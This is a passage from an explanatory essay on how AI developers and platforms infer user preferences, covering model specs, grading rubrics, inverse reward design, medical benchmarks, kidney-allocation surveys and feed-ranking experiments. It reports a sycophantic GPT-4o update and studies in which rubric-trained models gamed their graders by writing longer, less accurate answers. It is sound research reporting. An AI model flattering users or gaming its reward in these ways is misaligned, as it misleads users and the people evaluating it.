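A company can write down how its model should behave and train it to comply, instead of inferring what people want from their ratings. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a "chain of command", which sets out whose instructions take priority when those of OpenAI, outside developers and users conflict. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the document also commits the company to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks them to avoid flattery and not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest.

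These commitments resemble the duty of loyalty that some lawyers want to impose on AI developers, except that the companies wrote the terms and can change them. They also address a weakness of user ratings, because a developer can mark an answer down for flattery even if every user liked it.

Models do not always follow such documents. The GPT-4o update was sycophantic even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a revised version in February 2025, along with early results on how well the company's models adhered to it. The GPT-4o update came out ten weeks later.

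A specification affects training only after someone turns it into examples or rewards. Commonly, another language model grades answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that can come from a company's principles or from experts, such as physicians for medical answers. A rubric is also a proxy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified 20 admirable values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated grader favour flattery. They then trained a small model using rubrics that either emphasised or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised them.

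The researchers searched for troublesome values, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so this result isn't evidence that rubrics usually cause flattery. But a company that asks for a supportive chatbot should test whether the grader rewards agreement with the user as support.

### Addiction and advertising

A company's promises about how it trains a model may not match the goals of the team that sells it. In June 2026, 404 Media reported on a leaked Microsoft memo about Scout, the company's new AI assistant. According to *Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026), a vice-president had written that the team's goal was to "make people addicted" to it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that this was "absolutely a non goal" and that the company was doing the opposite. Its head of communications, Frank Shaw, said Scout was meant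 to give people more time back.

The memo is good evidence that at least one senior person had dependence in mind as a goal, and Nadella's rejection of it was unusually blunt. Neither shows how Microsoft judges new versions of Scout. A team that wanted to save people time would measure how long a task took with and without the assistant. It would be pleased if some users finished early and closed it, while a team judged on daily use would count those users as a loss.

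Advertising would strengthen this conflict. Battelle writes that OpenAI is building an advertising platform largely modelled on Meta's Instagram. Suppose a company earns one cent per advertisement and its assistant shows one after every three answers. The company earns one cent if the assistant settles a mortgage question in three answers, but three cents if it takes nine. The company would also gain by steering users towards advertisers' products, much as Schwab gained from its clients' cash.

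OpenAI's commitment not to optimise answers for revenue would rule out both if the company kept to it throughout training. But advertising income could influence which version the company released, even if no version had revenue in its reward function. Battelle offers no evidence that advertising has changed any assistant's answers. A company could test this by showing advertisements to a random half of its users and training and selecting a separate version for each group. It could then compare how long each version took to settle the same questions and how often it recommended an advertiser's product when a better one was available.

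## Studies that ask users and professionals what the system should aim at

A thumbs up shows that a user liked an answer, but not what she wants a medical or financial system to aim at. Researchers have tried to learn this by watching what people do, interpreting the rewards that developers write, and asking users, professionals and the public. Each method relies on an assumption about how people behave or answer questions.

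### Inferring an objective from actions and stated rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain someone's actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for actions that score well. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) traces the idea to a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A developer could apply the method to an investor's past trades to estimate how she weighs risk against return.

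The method assumes people act roughly in line with what they want. If an investor panicked in a crash and sold all her shares, the software may overestimate how much she dislikes risk. If she has never heard of index funds, it may infer she doesn't want them.

Developers make mistakes too, often because they write a reward with only certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The software treats the reward that the developer wrote as evidence about the reward she wanted. It assumes only that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the settings where she tested it. If S is the reward she wrote and R is a possible true reward, then

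probability of R, given S = prior probability of R × e^(β × V) / Z, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

V is the reward that software following S would earn in the test settings if R were the true reward. β measures how good the developer is at choosing rewards, and Z is the sum of e^(β × V) over all the rewards she could have written.

Suppose a developer builds software that prescribes either ibuprofen or paracetamol, and tests it only on patients with healthy kidneys. She could reward pain relief, which leads the software to give them ibuprofen, or low cost, which leads it to give them paracetamol. She chooses pain relief. The software initially assigns equal probability to three possible aims. The table shows each drug's value under each aim and the probability of each aim after her choice, with β = 2.

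| Possible true aim | Ibuprofen, healthy kidneys | Ibuprofen, kidney disease | Paracetamol | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 3 | 3 | 2 | 47% |
| Pain relief without kidney damage | 3 | −7 | 2 | 47% |
| Low cost | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6% |

The developer's choice makes it unlikely that her aim is low cost, but it gives no evidence about whether she cares about kidneys, because none of her test patients had kidneys at risk. For a patient with kidney disease, the average value across the three aims is −1.7 for ibuprofen and 2.1 for paracetamol, so the software gives paracetamol. Software that took her reward literally would give ibuprofen.

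Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot whose designer had rewarded it for reaching a goal and keeping off the grass but had never thought about lava. A robot that followed the reward as written drove through lava, while one using their method went around it. They also made the robot plan cautiously, which matters when the software rates an unfamiliar effect as equally likely to be good or bad, since the two possibilities would otherwise cancel out.

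The method fails if the software cannot represent the effect that the developer forgot. It also assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, an assumption that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the problem as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot therefore benefits from finding out what she wants before it acts. The prescribing software, for example, could ask the developer whether kidney damage matters. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games that does not require the person to be fully rational. In the resulting solutions, the person chooses some actions partly to show the robot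 what she wants.

Real users may not teach the system as helpfully. A patient filling in a form wants to finish it and may hide how much she drinks. The user's and the company's payoffs also differ if the company earns more from some answers than others, as Schwab did when its clients held cash.

### Risk questionnaires

Most automated investment advisers ask new clients about their goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk, and then build a portfolio. Feng and colleagues, who describe this process, think it personalises advice only in broad terms.

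A simple version gives points for each answer and sorts clients by their totals. Suppose a total of 13 to 18 counts as "balanced", with 60% in shares, and 19 or more counts as "growth", with 80%. A client who scores 18 one day and 19 the next, because she feels slightly braver, could go from having 60% of her savings in shares to 80%.

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) review ways of measuring people's attitudes to risk. They conclude that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones and that different methods give inconsistent results. For example, a client may say they would keep their investments through a 30% fall, but sell when it happens.

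Some answers don't fit the standard formula for risk aversion at all. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to make two choices:

- A certain $1 million, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million (and otherwise nothing).

Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Let u be the utility of each sum, with u(0) = 0. The first choice implies that u($1m) is greater than 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), so 0.11 × u($1m) is greater than 0.10 × u($5m). The second choice implies that 0.11 × u($1m) is less than 0.10 × u($5m). No utility function satisfies both inequalities, so software that estimates a single number for risk aversion will misrepresent anyone who chooses this way.

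### Learning from reactions to proposals

Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, replace the questionnaire with a series of proposals:

1. The software gives its outlook for the market and proposes an investment that suits its current estimate of the client's risk aversion. It can describe the investment in terms of possible gains and losses and their probabilities.
2. The client accepts the proposal or gives feedback on how well it suits her, including whether it is too cautious or too aggressive.
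3. The software works out what level of risk aversion would explain her feedback, updates its estimate and makes another proposal. This continues until she accepts.

The main model assumes that the client's utility from wealth x is −e^(−γx), where γ is her risk aversion. In one of Wang and Wong's simulations, shares have a 70% chance of rising 15% and a 30% chance of falling 10%. The best amount to invest is then

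ln[(0.7 × 0.15) / (0.3 × 0.10)] / (0.25 × γ), or about 5/γ

If we measure money in units of $10,000, a client with γ = 5 should put about $10,000 in shares and a client with γ = 4 about $12,500. If the software proposes $12,500 to the first client, she should say it is too aggressive.

Wang and Wong prove that the software can determine γ after one proposal if the client gives a perfectly accurate score and the direction of the error. For clients who answer less precisely, the software can average the values implied by their feedback. If three rounds imply 6.2, 4.1 and 5.3, the estimate is 5.2. If the errors average zero, the chance that the client finds the next proposal acceptable approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many rounds.

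In simulations where random shocks made the client's feedback less consistent in 40% of rounds, the first proposal scored 87.7%. By the ninth proposal, averaging had raised the score to 95.4% in one run and 99.7% in another. Relying only on the latest feedback gave 90.5% and 67.1%. No real clients took part, so the results show only that the arithmetic works if people behave as modelled.

That assumption is doubtful in a falling market, when a frightened client may give overly cautious answers in every round. Averaging would then narrow the software's uncertainty around the wrong number. The client also scores each proposal before she knows how it turns out, relying on the adviser's own forecast. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to get better ratings by raising people's hopes, and an adviser rewarded for accepted proposals could do the same. Another drawback is that the utility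 formula implies a client should put the same number of dollars in shares whether she has $50,000 or $5 million. The paper includes a version of the underlying model that avoids this, but its results about learning from scores don't cover that version.

### Copying or correcting a client's attitude to risk

Developers who could perfectly measure a client's risk aversion would still have to decide whether their software should act on it. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two approaches. A *proxy agent* represents the user and copies her attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* is meant to produce good outcomes, so its developers set its attitude to risk or restrict it to a range. Human agents also differ in this way, since a personal assistant mostly follows the client's wishes, while a lawyer also has to follow professional standards.

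The case for copying is that two people can agree on all the facts and still reasonably choose differently. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two diners who both much prefer a fashionable restaurant to a dull one and know that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. One tries the fashionable restaurant and the other books the dull one. An assistant that sent both to the same place would serve one of them badly.

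One argument for correction is that people who maximise expected utility tend to do better in the long run. This is more convincing for small, repeated decisions than for a pension, because nobody can average the result over many retirements. Developers also have a duty of care, which might require them to stop an agent from gambling a user's savings even if the user is reckless.

It seems sensible to copy a client's tastes but correct her mistakes. A questionnaire that asks only how much she would invest can't separate the two, because someone who wrongly believes that index funds often lose all their value may give the same answer as someone who knows the figures but can't sleep when her savings fall. Advisers who correct a client's mistakes can also substitute their own tastes for hers, as human advisers in Canada seem to have done.

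### Physicians' criteria for a good answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, records physicians' judgement of how medical chatbots should answer. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric of what a good answer should include or avoid.

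*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applies these rubrics to Google's AI-generated search summaries, explains the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, adds up their points and divides by the maximum possible. Suppose a man asks about chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and −8 for suggesting that he drive himself to hospital. An answer that tells him to call an ambulance or drive himself, without asking when the pain began, scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 13%.

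*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians who graded the same answer on the same criterion did not all agree. Most cases had only two graders, and 77% of all judgements were "met". Two graders who each chose "met" at random 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases, so much of the observed 77.5% agreement could be due to chance. The grading model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

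Little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in judgements, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the individual case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Developers could reduce some disagreement by giving graders more information, although Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

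*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports a smaller audit with worse agreement. Three urologists reviewed warnings that an AI auditor had raised about 124 consultations. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's accuracy depended on which urologist judged them. The paper suggests that reviewers settle disagreements about facts, such as whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, and that developers record the range of opinion on matters of judgement, such as whether a note is complete enough.

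Developers can also check that a rubric captures what its author thinks. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians picked the best and worst of several AI-written notes before writing a rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if every score it gave the best note was higher than every score it gave the worst. This check catches rubrics that fail to express the clinician's opinion, but it doesn't detect whether that opinion differs from the patient's.

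HealthBench can't show where patients and physicians disagree, because physicians wrote the criteria and graded the answers. A physician might give more points for urging a hospital visit than a patient who dreads hospitals would. To measure the difference, researchers would have to ask patients to weight the same criteria.

### Using rubrics as rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubrics to train a small language model on medical questions. In one version, the reward for an answer was the total weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight of all criteria. In another, a grading model gave the answer a single score based on the whole rubric.

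They used the second version to compare rubrics from different sources, testing each trained model on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held back from training. Training with physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%. Rubrics that a language model wrote from a reference answer did about as well, at 35.9%, but those it wrote without one gave 32.0%. Training on an overall rating without a rubric gave 23.9%. Rubrics therefore improved scores, but HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it favours a model that has learned to satisfy them.

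Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for gains that didn't extend beyond the rubric. They trained a model on medical rubrics and had three stronger language models compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without rubrics.

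After training, the model's answers scored about 1 point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer about chest pain than all the false or irrelevant things a model might add. Training therefore strongly rewarded the model for writing more, with little penalty for errors.

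A weak grader made the problem worse. When a cheap model graded answers during training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges were also language models, and no physician compared the answers, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with doctors and patients. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria for what to avoid and updating rubrics during training.

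### Asking the public who should get a kidney

Physicians have no special authority on some medical questions, such as whether a parent should get a kidney before someone without children. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. Software finds the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets may tie.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's views to break these ties. They first asked 100 people online to name attributes that should and shouldn't count. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each participant compared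 all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients.

The researchers turned the choices into scores p, using the formula

chance of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the formula that language-model developers use to turn ratings into rewards, with p in place of e^R.

| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, drinks rarely, healthy | 1.000 |
| 30, drinks rarely, cancer in remission | 0.236 |
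| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 |
| 70, drinks rarely, healthy | 0.070 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The table leaves out three of the eight kinds. The model predicts that people would choose the young heavy drinker over the healthy 70-year-old about 60% of the time, since 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) = 0.60.

These scores don't measure the value of a life. The top score is about four times the next one because most people agreed on which patient to choose, and they could agree even if they thought the difference was small. Freedman and colleagues also never asked whether one young patient should come before two old ones, so they kept the number of transplants at its maximum and used the scores only to choose between equally large sets of transplants.

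In simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But when the scores were used, the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. The change mostly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types. Replacing the scores with ones that were nearly equal to one another but kept the same order made little difference, which is reassuring because people's rankings are easier to establish than exact weights.

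The survey's wording probably affected which attributes people named. The instructions gave age as an example, and participants listed it 80 times as something that should count. Only 9 answers said criminal records should count, but Freedman and colleagues think more people might have agreed if asked directly. They advise against using their weights in a real exchange without involving patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

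Choices between pairs also leave out people's reasons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. It warns that a model may be inaccurate and lose people's trust if it doesn't capture how they make these decisions.

### Letting people help design the system

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project, involved people more closely in designing an algorithm for a service that transports donated food. *Power to the People?* (2022) cites it as an example of participation in building software for a community. Participants built models of their own priorities, and the models then voted on which organisation should receive each donation. A volunteer who cares about driving distance and a charity that cares about need each have a separate vote, so their answers aren't treated as noisy measurements of one shared opinion.

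*The Right to AI* (2025) says projects such as WeBuildAI suggest that participation can bring an algorithm's results closer to local values. People also tend to trust a tool more when they understand how and why it uses certain data. But people may trust a bad algorithm because they helped build it, so trust is weaker evidence than better results.

Consultations about a system's aims may leave out the people it affects most. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used software to score families' risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county held meetings with "external stakeholders" while developing it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined the official records and found that these stakeholders were largely agency staff, service providers and other professionals, along with advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Other researchers had recorded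 the concerns of affected families, but no official document mentions the designers considering them.

### When people have no settled preference

All these methods could fail if people make up their answers on the spot. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. One study had 30 participants and the other had 82.

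Participants almost never changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get a kidney. On controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. In one controversial case, one patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant, while the other would gain 20 years and had no dependant. The patients also differed in weight, waiting time and ability to work. Participants split 53% to 47%, and on average stuck to their usual choice 86% of the time. Participants changed their answers more often when they found a decision difficult.

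This is less instability than the objection suggests, but it occurs where a survey is most needed. Asking people to confirm their answers doesn't solve the problem. In the larger study, participants could go back after each choice, but they did so in fewer than 2% of trials for each repeated question.

Asking again on another day should help more. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, a single survey has a 14% chance of recording the other answer. Taking her majority answer from three sessions reduces this to about 5%, if her changes of mind are independent. But if she is evenly divided, repeating the question won't produce a preference, and recording her as undecided would be more accurate.

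Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, tested whether information about the stability of people's preferences helps software predict their choices in a similar set of repeated kidney surveys. This information raised one model's accuracy from 91.5% to 91.7% and lowered another's from 87.0% to 86.3%. Repeating questions therefore seems more useful for finding out which answers are firm than for improving predictions.

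Deliberation might help people who are undecided because they lack information. Freedman and colleagues suggest that those who set the weights should be able to ask experts about, for example, the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. Someone who had assumed the cancer would soon return might then change her ranking. If she still changed her mind from day to day, she would be unsure about the values themselves, which more facts wouldn't resolve.

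People also need to be able to revise their answers. Wang and Wong's adviser lets a client start a new round of proposals whenever she wants, and uses its last estimate in the meantime. A kidney exchange could review its weights every year, although any change would come too late for patients who had already missed a transplant. Each review takes people's time, and *The Right to AI* warns that they may tire of repeated consultations that lead to no tangible change.

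## Platform experiments on engagement, stated preferences and long-term outcomes

Surveys take up people's time, so companies with millions of users mostly infer what people want from their behavior. Social media feeds are the best-studied example. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year. It adds that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they have to use a week of clicks and return visits as a proxy for what happens months later.

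### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens X, which was called Twitter until July 2023, software gathers a few thousand posts that it could show her. For each post, a model predicts how likely she is to like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

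Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top of the feed. In March 2023, Twitter published the weights it used to calculate these scores, which no major platform had done before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that in the first version, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet.

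X published a new set of weights in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, lists the weights used below. The probabilities in the example are invented, and the real model makes about sixty predictions instead of four.

| Action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 4% |
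| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| **Score** | | **0.118** | **0.237** |

The insult scores twice as high as the photo, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If X weighted replies and likes equally, the photo would score 0.073 and the insult 0.057. The predictions would be the same in both cases, so the weights determine which post she sees first.

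The −234 weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular user will report the post, so it does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight would have almost no effect.

People who post for a living adapt to the ranking weights, for example by writing posts to attract replies when replies are weighted heavily. This is the adversarial kind of proxy failure. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X began labelling such posts in November 2026. According to X's description of the label, the ranking ignores these posts' predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force. He also found that X had raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" from 43.2 in August to 55.72 by early December.

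### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018 was an attempt to choose better weights. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to find that time more valuable. In 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* reported from internal documents that the scoring gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30.

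Comments are a reasonable sign that friends are talking to each other, but people also comment when they are furious. Facebook therefore counted an argument about immigration among a hundred strangers as many meaningful interactions. Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook's own researchers had found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread further. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. The team attributed the change to the algorithm, but this is one team's estimate, and politics changed in other ways over the same period.

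A later change to Facebook's ranking weights is better evidence of their effects. The company had counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, and in September 2020 it cut the weight to zero. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* that, according to Facebook's data scientists, people then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before. Facebook had therefore been promoting angry content for years without increasing activity.

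### When more use means less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a company could misjudge what its users want even if it cared only about their happiness, and not about the extra advertising revenue it earns when they stay longer. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

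In their model, each user has impulsive preferences, which respond only to the item in front of her, and reflective preferences, which take account of the whole visit. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective ones as what she really wants. A visit works like this:

- Each item is worth v to her on average, and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time.
- After each item there is a chance q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
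- After each item there is also a chance p that it hooks her impulsive side, and she moves on to the next one without thinking. She can leave only when this doesn't happen.

The expected number of items she looks at is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and her expected net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit she wants and the second the part where she is stuck. Her reflective side decides whether to open the app, so she stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

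Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and suppose the company keeps making its videos harder to put down.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

The company can observe only the middle column, where engagement rises by half and then collapses, with no warning in the data, when the user deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

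The company could also have increased visits to 15 items by finding videos that held her interest for longer. With p at 0 and q at 14/15, she looks at 15 items and her benefit is 7.5. Visit length can't distinguish this case from the one where she gains nothing.

Content that hooks people can also be good for them. Suppose funnier videos are both harder to put down (higher p) and more enjoyable (higher v), so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user's benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. A rule against all content that is hard to put down would therefore also make her worse off.

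The model shows that engagement can mislead a well-meaning company, but it contains no data on how often this happens. It also ranks a person's considered preferences above their impulsive ones. That seems right for someone who scrolls until 3 a.m. and regrets it, but less obviously right for someone who plans to watch a documentary but watches football instead and enjoys it more.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

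*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

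The table shows the difference between the engagement and chronological rankings in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets chosen by the algorithm were also more hostile to the other side and made readers feel worse about that side. In Twitter's own experiments, the engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the site. The ranking therefore increased use of the product while showing people political tweets they said they wanted less.

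Across tweets in general, readers rated those from the engagement ranking slightly higher than chronological ones. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random tweet from the engagement ranking would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time. Even this small lead contradicts the popular claim that engagement ranking fills feeds with things nobody wants. The engagement ranking also made readers a little happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The study's evidence against it mostly concerns politics. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports a more recent political finding in the same direction.

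Milli and colleagues then built a third ranking of the same tweets for each person, putting first the ones that person had said they wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore please people by sparing them criticism, much as a chatbot trained on approval ratings does. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by ranking the less hostile ones higher, hostile tweets became much rarer and the feed leaned less towards the reader's own side.

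The participants were fairly young and Democratic, and they gave their ratings at only one moment, straight after reading. The third ranking also had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. By contrast, a platform could search millions of posts for polite ones from the other political side.

To rank content by what users want, a platform first needs to know what that is, and platforms seldom ask. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, describes large unrealised benefits from signals other than engagement and names the quantity and quality of the data as one of the main obstacles. Surveys, for example, yield less data than likes, because a person may like thirty posts in the time it takes to answer one survey.

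### Experiments that re-ranked live feeds

Researchers used to need a platform's permission to change its feed. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues avoided this requirement by using a browser extension that reordered posts on X as people read them. When they moved hostile political posts down for ten days, people's feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

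Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 presidential election, they used an extension to show 9,386 Americans either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives, assigned at random. Two of the alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or political posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

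Taking the five together, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so this undid about two and a half years of growth.

Use fell only slightly, and not on every platform. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between what is good for business and what is good for society. The increase on X doesn't prove that X fails to meet its own goals, because it may be ranking posts for something other than time spent on desktop computers, such as advertising revenue. But it does make it harder for a company to claim that a healthier feed would ruin its business.

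Stray and colleagues found no effect on users' well-being. An index of the quality of users' recent experiences on social media fell by 0.038 standard deviations, a very small but statistically significant drop. Most of it came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. People may have disliked the news, which is often bad, or missed the posts that the new ones replaced. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant drop in the index, so reducing polarisation doesn't have to make users' experience worse.

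The well-being result is weaker evidence than the study's six-month duration and 9,386 participants might suggest. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so it left much of what participants saw unchanged. Far fewer people answered the last survey than the first. The researchers designed four of the five feeds to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news, so none was intended to make participants happier.

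Less polarisation also partly benefits other people, so these feeds may have served society while leaving their readers slightly worse off. Korinek and Balwit describe this conflict between serving one party and serving everyone affected. One response is to let users choose. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a tool that can re-rank a person's Twitter feed by values she selects. In the study, 141 people tried to pick out the re-ranked feed from a pair, which tests whether a change is noticeable but not whether it benefits anyone.

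### When early and late results differ

A one-week test of a new feed measures only what people do during that week. Sigerson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that changes rarely look good at first and turn out badly, or the reverse. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

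The exceptions matter more for user welfare than their number suggests, because many of them involve the quality of what people see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
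| Facebook used fewer quality rules for some users, such as those against clickbait | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |

A company that ran each of these three experiments for a month or less would have made the wrong decision every time, even by its own commercial standards. Sigerson and colleagues also list some price tests and "hyper-monetisation" in games, which raises revenue until the players leave.

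In a study published in 2015, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google found a similar delay with advertising. Users learn to ignore advertisements when they see many poor ones and to look at them when they see fewer, better ones. To measure this, the researchers showed groups of users different amounts of advertising for weeks. They then showed all the groups the same advertisements and attributed any difference in how often they clicked to what the users had learned.

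According to Sigerson and colleagues, Google's data fit a curve that rises steeply and then levels off:

learned effect after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

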